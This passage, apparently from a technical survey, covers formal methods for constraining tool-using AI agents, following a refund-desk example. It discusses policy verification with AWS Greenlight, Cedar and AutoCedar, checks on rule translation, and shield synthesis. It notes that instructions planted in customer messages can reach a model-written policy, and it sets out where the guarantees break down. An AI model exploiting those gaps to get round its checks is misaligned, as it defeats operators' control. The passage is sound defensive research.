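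Writing rules by hand works for a shop with three rules but becomes slow with 88. AWS Greenlight, announced in preview on 1 December 2026, gives more of the drafting to a language model. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that the model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. Automated reasoning then looks for conflicts and for routes to resources outside the approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can check directly for overblocking by seeing which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports AWS's claim that Greenlight's proofs remove the need for repeated testing.

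The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that the solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools, and that the rules can depend on earlier steps. This seems to recover some of the analysis that Dogwood gave up in August. The proofs still assume that tools return correct results. If `verify_customer` wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the refund that follows.

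Rules written in advance have to cover every task the agent might get, so they tend to be broad. Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian presented in *Contextual Agent Security: A Policy for Every Purpose* (2025), has a model write a new policy for each task. For a complaint about order 81, that policy could bar the agent from all other orders from the start. Progent, another 2025 system, can also generate rules while the agent is working, so they can reflect what it has found out.

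A model can fit rules to a task better if it writes them later, but by then it may have read more text from outside. For example, if it writes the policy after the agent opens a customer's messages, instructions planted in those messages can end up in the policy. Writing the policy before the agent opens the messages prevents this, as does keeping their text away from the model that writes the policy.

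Rules compiled from the agent's own reasons belong at the late end of this range and need the most protection, which Cedar's comparison of policy sets could provide. Each time a model turns a stated reason into new policies, the gateway could compare the new set with the shop's original and reject it if it permits any request that the original denies. The model could then rewrite the policies freely while preserving narrowing. The comparison works only for policies without temporal conditions, so the agent's reasons could change the limits on orders and amounts, but the rules about verification and approval would have to stay fixed for the whole run.

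## Checking that the formal rule says what the sentence meant

Cedar's comparison can show that a new set of policies permits nothing that the shop's original set denies. Because the solver compares only formulas, it can't check whether the original set means what the shop wrote in English.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list-sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A verifier can't detect the omission, because it works only from the specification.

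R2 can go wrong in the same way. If a model translates it as `amount > 200 → approved`, a program can prove that the gateway enforces this formula on every call, but the gateway will still let refunds of exactly 200 euros through without approval. Catching the mistake requires independent evidence of what the sentence meant.

### Broken, contradictory and empty rules

The easiest checks, such as the syntax and schema checks that Mondl and colleagues ran on their hospital rules, use only the formal text, so they catch only rules that would be wrong under any reading of the sentence.

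A solver finds contradictions by checking whether any case could satisfy several rules at once. A contradiction often means that the translation has lost an exception. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example from Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, but later grants refunds in special circumstances, such as denied boarding. The translator wrote both as rules without exceptions, so the formal policy both granted and refused a refund to a passenger denied boarding. The system flagged the case as impossible and listed the two rules responsible, but a person had to decide which rule should take precedence.

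The original text may also be faulty. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), the translations of all 64 safety requirements passed a check, but a solver still found defects in the requirements themselves.

Vacuous rules are easier to miss because they never cause an error. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues showed in 2001 that a temporal formula can hold for the wrong reason, for example because its condition never arises, and commercial model checkers now routinely check for this. *LASA* (2025) describes a test that replaces one part of the formula with "true", then with "false". If the system satisfies both versions or neither, that part has no effect.

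The formula `G (review(o) → ¬refund(o))` forbids refunds during a fraud review. If none of the shop's tools starts a review, `review(o)` is always false and the formula holds on every trace. Replacing `refund(o)` with "true" or "false" doesn't change this, so the ban is vacuous. A model checker works from a complete model of the system, but the shop has only the agent's logs. If a rule has never applied in the logs, it might be vacuous, or the situation it covers might just be rare.

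### Cases with known answers

None of these checks catches `amount > 200`, but a labelled test trace can. The trace is a short run with the correct verdict attached, and whoever writes it should work from the sentence without looking at the formula. For R2, five traces expose five plausible mistakes:

| Attempted refund | Correct verdict | Wrong rule that the trace exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 euros, no approval | Allow | Every refund needs approval |
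| 200 euros, no approval | Block | Only refunds above 200 euros need approval |
| 350 euros, manager refused | Block | A call to `ask_manager` is enough |
| 350 euros, manager approved 250 | Block | Approval covers any amount on the order |
| 350 euros, manager approved 350 | Allow | No refund may reach 200 euros |

Traces labelled "allow" matter as much as the others, as a study of bans shows. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) examined bans that one of the researchers and three language models had written from the text of five public access policies. They had the full policies, so they could check each ban against every possible request. Where the text contained an explicit restriction, such as "only X may do Y", 16 of the researcher's 23 bans and 63 of the models' 109 blocked something that the policy allows.

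In 97% of the counterexamples, a different rule granted the request that the ban blocked. The word "only" applied to one section of the text, but the ban applied it everywhere. Without a check, the four sets of bans would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the policies grant. A shop could make the same mistake if its section on gift cards says "only a manager may issue refunds" and the formal rule stops other staff from issuing any refund. A test case labelled "allow", in which a clerk refunds an ordinary credit-card purchase, would reveal the mistake.

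Traces also suit human reviewers, who often misread formulas. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) translated sections of Virginia's driving law into temporal logic. For each formula, a program then generated a short trace violating it. Reviewers confirmed that 89 of 106 such traces also broke the law as written. They confirmed a violation only when they were sure, so some of the other 17 formulas may still be correct. But one confirmed trace doesn't show that the rest of its formula is right.

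### Translating the rule back into English

If one model reads both the sentence and the formula to judge whether they agree, the sentence can bias its reading of the formula. A model that has just read "sort this list", for example, tends to find sorting in the specification. Amster and colleagues therefore use two models. One describes the specification in English without access to the original request, and the other compares that description with the request.

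The test set had 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements about programs and mathematics. The score averages the share of correct statements accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. A single model shown both the requirement and the formal statement scored 80% to 84%, and the two-step method scored 88% to 93%. Part of the gain came from a list of harmless rewrites in the prompt. When the single model also had the list, the two-step method led by only 4 to 6 points. When the second model in the two-step method also saw the formal statement, the lead nearly disappeared with the strongest judge.

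English descriptions can also hide a difference between formulas. For example, "no refund until the customer is verified" fits both `U` and `W`. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a third translation, from the English description back into logic, and uses a solver to check whether the new formula is equivalent to the original. If it isn't, a model identifies the first translation that lost meaning, corrects it and redoes the later ones.

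They applied this to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Between 45% and 67% passed at the first attempt, depending on the model and the body of law. After up to three repairs, 79% to 86% passed. The best pairing, with GPT-5.2 translating and Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosing the errors, got 91% of traffic rules and 95% of wildlife rules to pass. The remaining 5% to 21% of rules have no verified translation, so a shop would have to send them to a person.

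Passing the check is useful evidence of a faithful translation, but far from proof. A separate language model compared the original rules with their English descriptions and found a serious mismatch in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. This comparison is noisy. In a small blind review, one of the researchers judged 13 of 14 passing translations and 8 of 11 failing ones faithful, so a failure often doesn't mean the formula is wrong.

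The method also has a blind spot that matters for R2:

1. The model translates R2 as `amount > 200 → approved`.
2. The description reads "refunds above 200 euros need approval".
3. The second formula is again `amount > 200 → approved`.

The formulas match, so the rule passes. The shop should also compare the English texts, because someone who sees "above 200 euros" next to "200 euros or more" could still spot the error. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a more systematic comparison, clause by clause and in both directions, which should also help find dropped conditions.

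### Comparing independent translations

Another approach is to translate the same sentence several times and have a solver compare the results. An and colleagues use it in an AWS service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. The service translates the policy in advance, then translates each answer with three language models. By default it approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy. This is unusually close to compiling an agent's own reasons, because a model wrote the answers being translated.

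The test used 563 questions with answers, each checked three times. The service approved 1.8% of the answers it should have rejected, compared with 4.8% when it used a single translation. An and colleagues also report "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. However, a system that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and the service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, down from 28.0% with a single translation.

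After a person spent several hours correcting the formal version of the Ryanair policy, the service approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and made no wrong approvals in 62 test cases. About a third of those cases had not been used to make the corrections. Some questions required a decision about the policy itself. For example, the text offers a refund after a five-hour delay but leaves open whether passengers who still took the flight qualify.

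How often translations agree depends heavily on the text. Saha and colleagues generated four translations of each input. All four were equivalent for 86.7% of the short robot instructions, which averaged nine words, but for only 25% of the driving-law sections, which averaged 273 words. Translations can also agree and still be wrong, because models may make the same mistake. If they all translate "needs a manager's approval" as a requirement that the agent has called `ask_manager`, whether or not the manager approved, the solver will find the translations equivalent.

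### Approving the rule in small pieces

People also review policies better when they can see what a policy allows. In a user study reported in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), readable summaries of the allowed requests raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of a review. AutoCedar, a later system from the same group, splits the rules into pieces small enough to approve one at a time.

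Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, explain the system with a musician who shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream released tracks, and the app denies everything else. AutoCedar compiles such requirements into Cedar in five steps:

1. **Vocabulary.** A language model proposes the schema in pieces, each declaring, for example, one attribute or one action. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
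2. **Map.** The model records which requests each sentence concerns and how the sentences combine. "The producer may also download any track" could add a second way to get permission, or it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The map has to commit to one reading, and the reviewer can object. If the text doesn't state whether a list of permissions is complete, AutoCedar asks.
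3. **Conditions.** The model writes each sentence as a short condition, such as `principal.isProducer`. After automatic checks for errors and for conditions that are always true or always false, the reviewer sees the condition in plain English beside its source sentence.
4. **Target.** Ordinary code combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A *floor* is a set of requests that the final policy must allow. A *ceiling* marks the most that it may allow, so the policy must deny everything outside it.
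5. **Policy.** The model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the model has to try again, and it can't change the target.

A failed check usually produces a counterexample, which AutoCedar passes to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver returned a case in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the instruction was to tighten the policy. These instructions seem to help. On 100 tasks with fixed targets, GPT-5.5 met 94 targets with the verifier's ordinary feedback and all 100 with AutoCedar's.

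### A floor and a ceiling for R2

Suppose the shop lets the agent refund any verified customer, subject to R2, and permits no other refunds. For a verified customer, AutoCedar's method gives:

- **Floor:** the policy must allow the refund if `amount < 200 ∨ approved`.
- **Ceiling:** the policy must deny the refund unless `amount < 200 ∨ approved`.

The conditions are the same because the shop has listed every way to get a refund, so the rules leave no case open.

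To find a request that separates the faithful rule from the wrong one, the solver looks for something that the wrong rule allows and the faithful rule denies:

`(amount ≤ 200 ∨ approved) ∧ ¬(amount < 200 ∨ approved)`

This simplifies to `amount = 200 ∧ ¬approved`, a refund of exactly 200 euros without approval. The wrong policy breaks the ceiling in this case, so the model has to tighten the policy. A policy that refuses every refund stays within the ceiling but breaks the floor, for example when the refund is 150 euros, so a floor would catch the kind of overblocking the hospital rules may have caused.

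It is also easier to answer "May the agent refund exactly 200 euros without approval?" than to say which of two formulas is right. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) use cases like this, where translations differ, to choose between them. They order the candidates from strict to permissive and ask a model only about the extra cases that each looser candidate would allow. In 20 examples from cloud security, this method never selected a rule that was too permissive, whereas a majority vote among the translations did so in five. When the same model had to judge each formula as a whole, it also failed in five examples, and in another six it rejected every candidate.

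The floor and ceiling are correct only if the condition the reviewer approved is correct. If the reviewer mistakenly accepts `amount ≤ 200 ∨ approved`, both will contain the error, and the solver will certify a policy that pays out 200 euros without approval.

AutoCedar's test results show the same weakness. Vatsa and colleagues used 200 requirements, each with an independently compiled correct policy, called the gold policy. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the gold policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies all met their targets, so the targets were wrong. In 17 of them, the floor included a request that the gold policy denies, so the finished policy allowed a request it should have blocked. A language model had written the requirements from structured specifications. Real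 documents are usually less explicit, so they may well produce more errors.

### The wrong vocabulary

Vatsa and colleagues warn that no later check can detect a mistake in the vocabulary. Their example is "band members may download any track". If the schema gives each user a role, the condition becomes:

`principal.role == "band member"`

This would let a member of any band download the album. In their run, the model instead gave each album a band and each band a list of members:

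`resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)`

With the first version, every floor, ceiling and counterexample would use the role, because the solver builds its test requests from the schema, which doesn't distinguish this band's members from another's.

R1 has the same problem. If the shop's vocabulary contains only `customer_verified`, with no order attached, no formal test can describe an agent that verifies order 81 and refunds order 82. AutoCedar can extend a schema when a condition needs a missing term, but `customer_verified` looks complete, so the reviewer has to notice the missing order when approving the vocabulary. Writing some test cases in English beforehand may help, because anyone who tries to encode the case of orders 81 and 82 will find that the vocabulary can't express it.

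In another experiment, AutoCedar had to create its own vocabulary from requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records. It could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation with the same model could express 253 and decided only 109 correctly. Most of direct generation's errors came from the medical system, where its vocabulary was generic enough to express most requests but missed distinctions that the rules depended on. The shop could therefore overrate a broad vocabulary if it counts only how many requests the vocabulary can express.

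### Where meaning gets lost

| What gets lost | Example | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Only a manager may issue refunds", from the section on gift cards, blocks every refund by the agent | A labelled credit-card refund that the rules should allow |
| Exceptions | The ban on refunds for flights that operated also covers denied boarding | A contradiction check, if the exception became a separate rule; otherwise a labelled trace |
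| "Also" | The producer may download only if they are in the band too | Review of the map from sentences to requests |
| Unstated cases | "Refunds under 200 euros need no manager" leaves larger refunds open | A search for requests inside the ceiling but outside every floor |
| Vague terms | "Within a reasonable time" becomes 14 days in one translation and 30 in another | Comparison of independent translations |
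| Boundaries | "200 euros or more" becomes `amount > 200` | A labelled refund of exactly 200 euros |
| Links between things | Verifying one order unlocks another | Review of the vocabulary |

For vague terms and unstated cases, the check can only find the question, and the shop has to answer it.

### Limits that the agent states during a run

The shop can review R1, R2 and R3 once, before the agent starts work, but nobody can review every limit the agent states while it works. The `limits` form avoids most of the problem because it needs no translation. If the shop accepts free text, it could use three translations, although An and colleagues report that their service takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average.

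Narrowing makes disagreement between translations less dangerous. If `N₁`, `N₂` and `N₃` are the sets of calls that the three translations allow, the program can permit only `P ∩ N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ N₃`, which is within the shop's rules `P`. But one bad translation can block a legitimate refund. If two translations limit the agent to order 81 and the third limits it to order 18, no refund is possible. The program could then prompt the agent to restate its limit in the form.

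## Computing which actions to allow

A shield must block both calls that violate the formula immediately and calls that make a later violation unavoidable, so a correct formula isn't enough to decide which calls to allow at each step. The method for finding the second kind comes from circuit design and reinforcement learning, where engineers write the specification themselves. None of the systems in this section compiles an agent's own reasons.

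### A refund case with four calls

Suppose a customer wants 350 euros back for a broken parcel. R1 to R3 apply, and the shop adds two rules:

- The agent must refund or reject within four calls, not counting `done`.
- The agent may reject only after sending the customer a notice with `notify`.

The manager may approve, refuse or not answer. To keep the example small, we assume that `notify`, `refund` and `reject` always succeed and that no answer arrives late.

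The deadline turns R3 from an obligation into a safety property, because once a trace has four calls and no decision, no later action can satisfy R3.

Now suppose the agent has verified the customer and asked the manager, who didn't answer. It has two calls left and is about to ask again, which no rule forbids. But if the manager still doesn't answer, the agent will have one call left. It won't be able to refund, because it has no approval, or to reject, because it hasn't sent a notice.

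### Turning the rules into a game

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced shields for hardware that is too complex to verify. One example is a traffic light controller that must never show green to both roads. The shield sits behind the controller and can change its output. A shield must satisfy *correctness*, meaning the controller and shield together always obey the rules, and *minimum interference*, meaning the shield changes the output only when necessary and as little as possible.

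Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to learning agents. For the refund agent, the construction goes like this:

1. Translate the specification into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace step by step. Here the state records how many calls are left, whether the customer is verified, whether the manager has approved this refund, whether the agent has sent a notice, and whether the case is closed. Any violation leads to an error state.
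2. Write a second automaton that models the environment by listing the results each tool can return.
3. Combine the two into a *product*, a graph whose states pair a state of one automaton with a state of the other.
4. Treat the graph as a game. The agent picks a call, and the environment picks any result that the model allows. The agent loses if the game reaches an error state.
5. Find the *winning region* `W`, the set of states from which the agent can always avoid the error states, whatever results come back.
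6. In each state, allow only the calls that are certain to keep the agent in `W`.

To find `W`, the program works backwards from the error states. Let `δ(s, a, r)` be the state that follows when the agent makes call `a` in state `s` and gets result `r`. The program starts with the set `D₀` of error states and repeatedly enlarges it:

`Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : every call a has a possible result r with δ(s, a, r) ∈ Dᵢ}`

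When the set stops growing, everything outside it is `W`. The allowed calls are then:

`allow(s) = {a : δ(s, a, r) ∈ W for every possible result r}`

The mask contains all the other calls. Every state in `W` has at least one allowed call, and every allowed call leads back into `W`, so the agent can't break a rule or get stuck. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

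### Solving the refund case backwards

An open case with no calls left is an error. With one call left, the agent is safe if it has sent a notice, because it can reject, or if the customer is verified and the manager has approved, because it can refund. In any other state with one call left, the agent cannot avoid an error.

The agent is always safe with two or more calls left, because it can send a notice and then reject. So apart from the error states themselves, it only needs to avoid states where it has one call left, has not sent a notice, and has no usable approval.

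| Call | What has just happened | Allowed calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case has opened | `verify_customer`, `ask_manager`, `notify` |
| 2 | The customer is verified | `verify_customer`, `ask_manager`, `notify` |
| 3 | The manager didn't answer | `notify` |
| 4 | The agent has sent a notice | `reject` |

At call three, the shield blocks `refund`, `reject` and `done` because each would break a rule immediately. It also blocks a second `ask_manager` because if the manager didn't reply, the agent would be in a losing state.

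Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The model here includes silence as a possibility but doesn't specify how likely it is, so the shield has to block the second request.

Unfortunately, a customer with a broken parcel still gets a rejection because the manager was busy. Allowing five calls instead of four would fix this, because the agent could ask the manager twice and still have enough calls left to send a notice and reject.

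### Masking a choice or correcting it

At call three, a pre-shield for the refund agent could remove `ask_manager` from the tool list or block it with a token-level mask. A post-shield would replace the call after the agent chooses `ask_manager`.

Replacement works well for a traffic light, which must always show something, but it's more awkward for tool calls. If the program replaces `ask_manager` with `notify`, it also has to write the notice, and the model may write its next message as if it had asked the manager. Unlike a circuit, a harness has time to refuse the call and let the model try again.

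Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the first safe one. They tested shields in four settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without crashing or, in one version, staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards. In the larger grid, which also had a moving opponent, the robot found the best route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices.
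- **Driving.** A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari submarine game, the rules covered when to surface. The shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged.
- **Water tank.** The agent had to keep a 100-litre tank from overflowing or running dry, and had to leave the valve in each position for at least three seconds. Shielded agents found the best strategy in much less time.

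As in the refund case, the shield for the water tank blocks actions early. Up to two litres a second can flow in, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve once the tank holds more than 93 litres, well before it would overflow. The game used to compute this shield had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

The construction guarantees that there are no violations when the model is right, and in the grid worlds the model was exact, so their absence is not surprising. The more informative result is that shielding didn't make the agents worse at their tasks and often helped them learn faster. But these agents were learning from scratch, so the speed-up may not carry over to a language model that already knows how to handle a complaint.

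### When the manager will probably answer

Treating every possible result as equally serious can be too cautious. Suppose the shop's records show that the manager approves 70% of requests and leaves the rest unanswered. The program can then model the case as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which gives a probability for each result of each action.

A *probabilistic shield* computes the risk of each call, assuming the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. At call three, `notify` has a risk of 0, because the agent can then reject. A second `ask_manager` has a risk of 0.3. Verifying the customer again has a risk of 1, because it uses up a call and achieves nothing.

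Whether the shield allows `ask_manager` now depends on how much risk the shop tolerates. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that allows a call if its risk is at most a fixed limit `ε`. The shield blocks the second request if the limit is 0.1 and allows it if the limit is 0.3.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action `a` if:

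`δ · val(a) ≤ optval`

Here `val(a)` is the risk of `a`, `optval` is the lowest risk of any action in that state, and `δ` is a number between 0 and 1 (not the transition function above). Setting `δ` to 1 allows only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 allows every action.

In the refund case, the safest call has no risk, so `optval` is 0 and any `δ` above 0 blocks the second request, even if the manager approved 99% of the time. The paper's introduction describes `δ` as a limit on how much an action may add to the risk, which would allow the request at 0.3, but the formal definition compares ratios.

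Strangely, the ratio also makes the shield more lenient about `ask_manager` when the email server is less reliable. If `notify` fails 10% of the time, even the safest call at step three has a risk of 0.1, and the shield now allows `ask_manager` for any `δ` up to one third. A relative rule makes sense where every option is risky and a fixed limit might rule them all out, but a shop that has promised to meet a deadline is probably better off with a fixed limit.

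Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. They learned how the ghosts behave from smaller mazes, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. These are the results over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
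| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% with a shield that covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

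Some tolerance for risk can also help an agent learn. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a simulated drone delivering packages in gusty wind. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with risk limits of 3% and 5% than with a limit of zero or with no shield.

### Small risks that add up

A shield that evaluates each step separately doesn't necessarily limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with four steps and an overall risk limit of 10%. At each step, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time because the agent could still take only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴).

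A shield can also be too strict. Suppose the shop accepts missing the deadline in up to 10% of its 350-euro cases. If the agent asks the manager twice, it misses the deadline only when both requests go unanswered, which happens in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). That meets the target, and 91% of customers get their refund instead of 70%. But a shield with a limit of 0.1 blocks the second request, because the risk of missing the deadline is already 0.3 by call three.

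Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no general method can avoid both mistakes. Their counterexample works like this:

1. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two places. In each, it can take a safe action or one that is certain to end badly. The overall risk limit is 50%.
2. An agent that takes the bad action only in the first place has a risk of exactly 50%, which is acceptable. So is an agent that takes it only in the second place.
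3. An agent that takes it in both places is certain to end badly.
4. The shield sees only the place the agent has reached, and can't tell what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows the bad action in both places, it allows the third agent. If it blocks the action in either place, it interferes with an acceptable agent.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that didn't arise, and adds up the risks the agent has actually taken. For the second request to the manager, it multiplies the 0.3 chance of reaching that point by the 0.3 risk to get 0.09, and allows the call under a 10% limit. This weakens the guarantee, because the agent might also take risks in situations that the shield hasn't encountered.

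A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those situations. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it allowed only what a zero-risk shield would allow.

A shop may find it most practical to build the shield from its logs. The program starts with the strictest shield and adds recorded choices one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst behaviour the shield then allows stays within the limit. Shields built this way kept the guarantee and allowed far more than the pessimistic one. But they can need a lot of data, and the order of additions matters, because a useless choice added early can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a better one. The program should update the shield only between runs, since Heck and colleagues show that updating it at every step can break the guarantee.

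### Obligations without a deadline

Some obligations have no deadline. If the shop requires only that the agent decide eventually, no finite number of requests to the manager breaks the rule, so an ordinary safety shield might let the agent keep asking forever.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, deal with this using *strategy templates*. A template marks certain actions in the game graph in one of three ways:

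- The agent must never take an *unsafe* action.
- It must eventually stop taking a *co-live* action.
- If it keeps returning to states where a *live group* of actions is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

A shield called a STAR enforces the template by adjusting the probabilities of the agent's actions. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. It makes a co-live action less likely each time the agent takes it, and the actions in a live group more likely each time the agent could take one of them but doesn't.

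Suppose the agent has sent a notice and now chooses `ask_manager` with probability 0.9 and `reject` with probability 0.1. If `reject` is in a live group, its new weight is `0.1 + γ · n`, where `n` is the number of missed opportunities and `γ` is the weight added for each one. With `γ = 0.2`, the weight after three missed opportunities is 0.7, so the agent rejects with a probability of about 44% (0.7 / (0.9 + 0.7)). The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a threshold `θ`. With `θ = 0.1`, it removes `ask_manager` after 40 missed opportunities, and the agent then has to reject.

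A small `γ` leaves the agent's behaviour nearly unchanged at first, and Anand, Nayak and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the loss of reward can be made as small as desired. The method requires knowing which results are possible, but not how likely they are. In their simulation, a robot visits required areas more often as `γ` increases.

However, the guarantee applies to runs that never end, so if the harness stops the refund agent after 25 calls, the agent may still not have decided. The shield also needs the probability of each action, which a harness may have to estimate by sampling the language model's next call several times. For a refund desk, a deadline is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

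### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that a shielded agent never breaks a rule rests on four assumptions.

The model of the environment has to be correct, including its probabilities. In the model for the refund case, `refund` always succeeds. If the payment service fails at call four, the case misses its deadline even though the shield worked correctly. The 9% figure for two unanswered requests is right only if the requests are independent, but a manager who is away until Monday will miss both.

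If a tool returns a result that the environment model excludes, the shield constructed by Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action from that point on, because the agent counts as having won the game. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only environments that fit the model. A shop should instead stop the run and call a person.

Grounding also has to be correct. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep an agent out of any state labelled "collision", but it can't make a vision system recognise objects correctly.

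The third assumption is complete mediation, meaning that no action bypasses the shield. Even a legitimate refund that a colleague makes through another system violates this assumption, because the shield's record of the case is then wrong.

Finally, the agent must be able to satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. If `notify` can also fail, every notice might fail and every request to the manager might go unanswered. No sequence of calls then guarantees a decision within four calls, so the opening state is outside `W` and no shield can give an absolute guarantee. The shop would have to accept some risk or relax a rule, for example by counting a handoff to a person as closing the case.

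### Environments that are unknown or partly hidden

Often nobody knows the exact probabilities. *Robust* shields assume that an adversary picks them from a permitted range, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the manager's approval rate is between 50% and 80%, the shield would use 50% and put the risk of the second request at 0.5. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the model from experience. A learned model can also contain errors, especially about events too rare to appear in the data.

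The program may also lack access to the full state. Suppose `notify` reports only that the message is "queued". The customer may or may not have received it, so the program must allow only calls that are safe in both cases. With one call left and no approval, no call is safe in both cases. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, finding the best strategy in such environments is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm, but a program can often compute a cautious shield that also blocks some safe actions.

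### How large the game can get

The product graph grows quickly. Each order in the refund case has three yes-or-no facts (verified, notified and approved), which gives eight combinations. If one run covers ten orders, there are 8¹⁰ combinations, or about a billion, before counting the calls left. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, reports that state-of-the-art methods can handle billions of states and warns that real applications may need far more.

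The main remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For one Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues reduced about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by ignoring which dots the player had already eaten. They then computed the shield separately for each ghost. The largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor core. For the shop, all that matters about a refund's amount is whether it reaches 200 euros and whether the approval covers it, so a few categories can replace thousands of amounts.

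The shop could also compute a separate game for each order, but this works only if no rule links the orders. Suppose two orders have open cases, each case needs two calls (a notice and a rejection), and the agent has three calls left in total. Three calls satisfy each order's shield, which accounts for only one case, but the two cases together need four.

Probabilistic shields with strict guarantees have often relied on linear programming, which scales poorly. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a more scalable method for cases where the safety-relevant part of the environment is known.

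Tool calls don't require some of the computation in the original hardware method. Bloem and colleagues give a running time that is exponential in the number of states of the rule automaton, because after each faulty output their shield tracks every state that the circuit might have been meant to reach. A harness that refuses a call has an exact record of which calls have run, so it has only one state to track.

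### Adding the agent's own limits

The shop can solve the game for its own rules before the agent starts, but each limit the agent states during a run changes the game. Removing the excluded calls from the allowed set without solving the game again can leave the agent stuck, even if stated limits can restrict only `refund` calls.

Suppose the manager approves the 350 euros at call two, and the agent wastes call three by verifying the customer again. It has one call left and hasn't sent a notice, so the shield allows only `refund`. If the agent now states that it will refund no more than 300 euros, it has no legal call left.

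The program should therefore add the limit to the specification, solve the game again, and accept the limit only if the current state is still in the winning region. Solving a game this small should take very little time. With strategy templates, a program can similarly merge the template for a new rule into the existing one during a run, provided the agent can still satisfy all the rules together.

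## Training an agent under temporal-logic constraints

A shield controls which calls go through and can leave the agent unchanged. The alternative is to train the agent until its policy satisfies the formula without a shield. Most research on this approach trains small neural networks in grid worlds and robot simulators, so the refund agent is used here only to illustrate the methods.

### Rewarding an agent for following a rule

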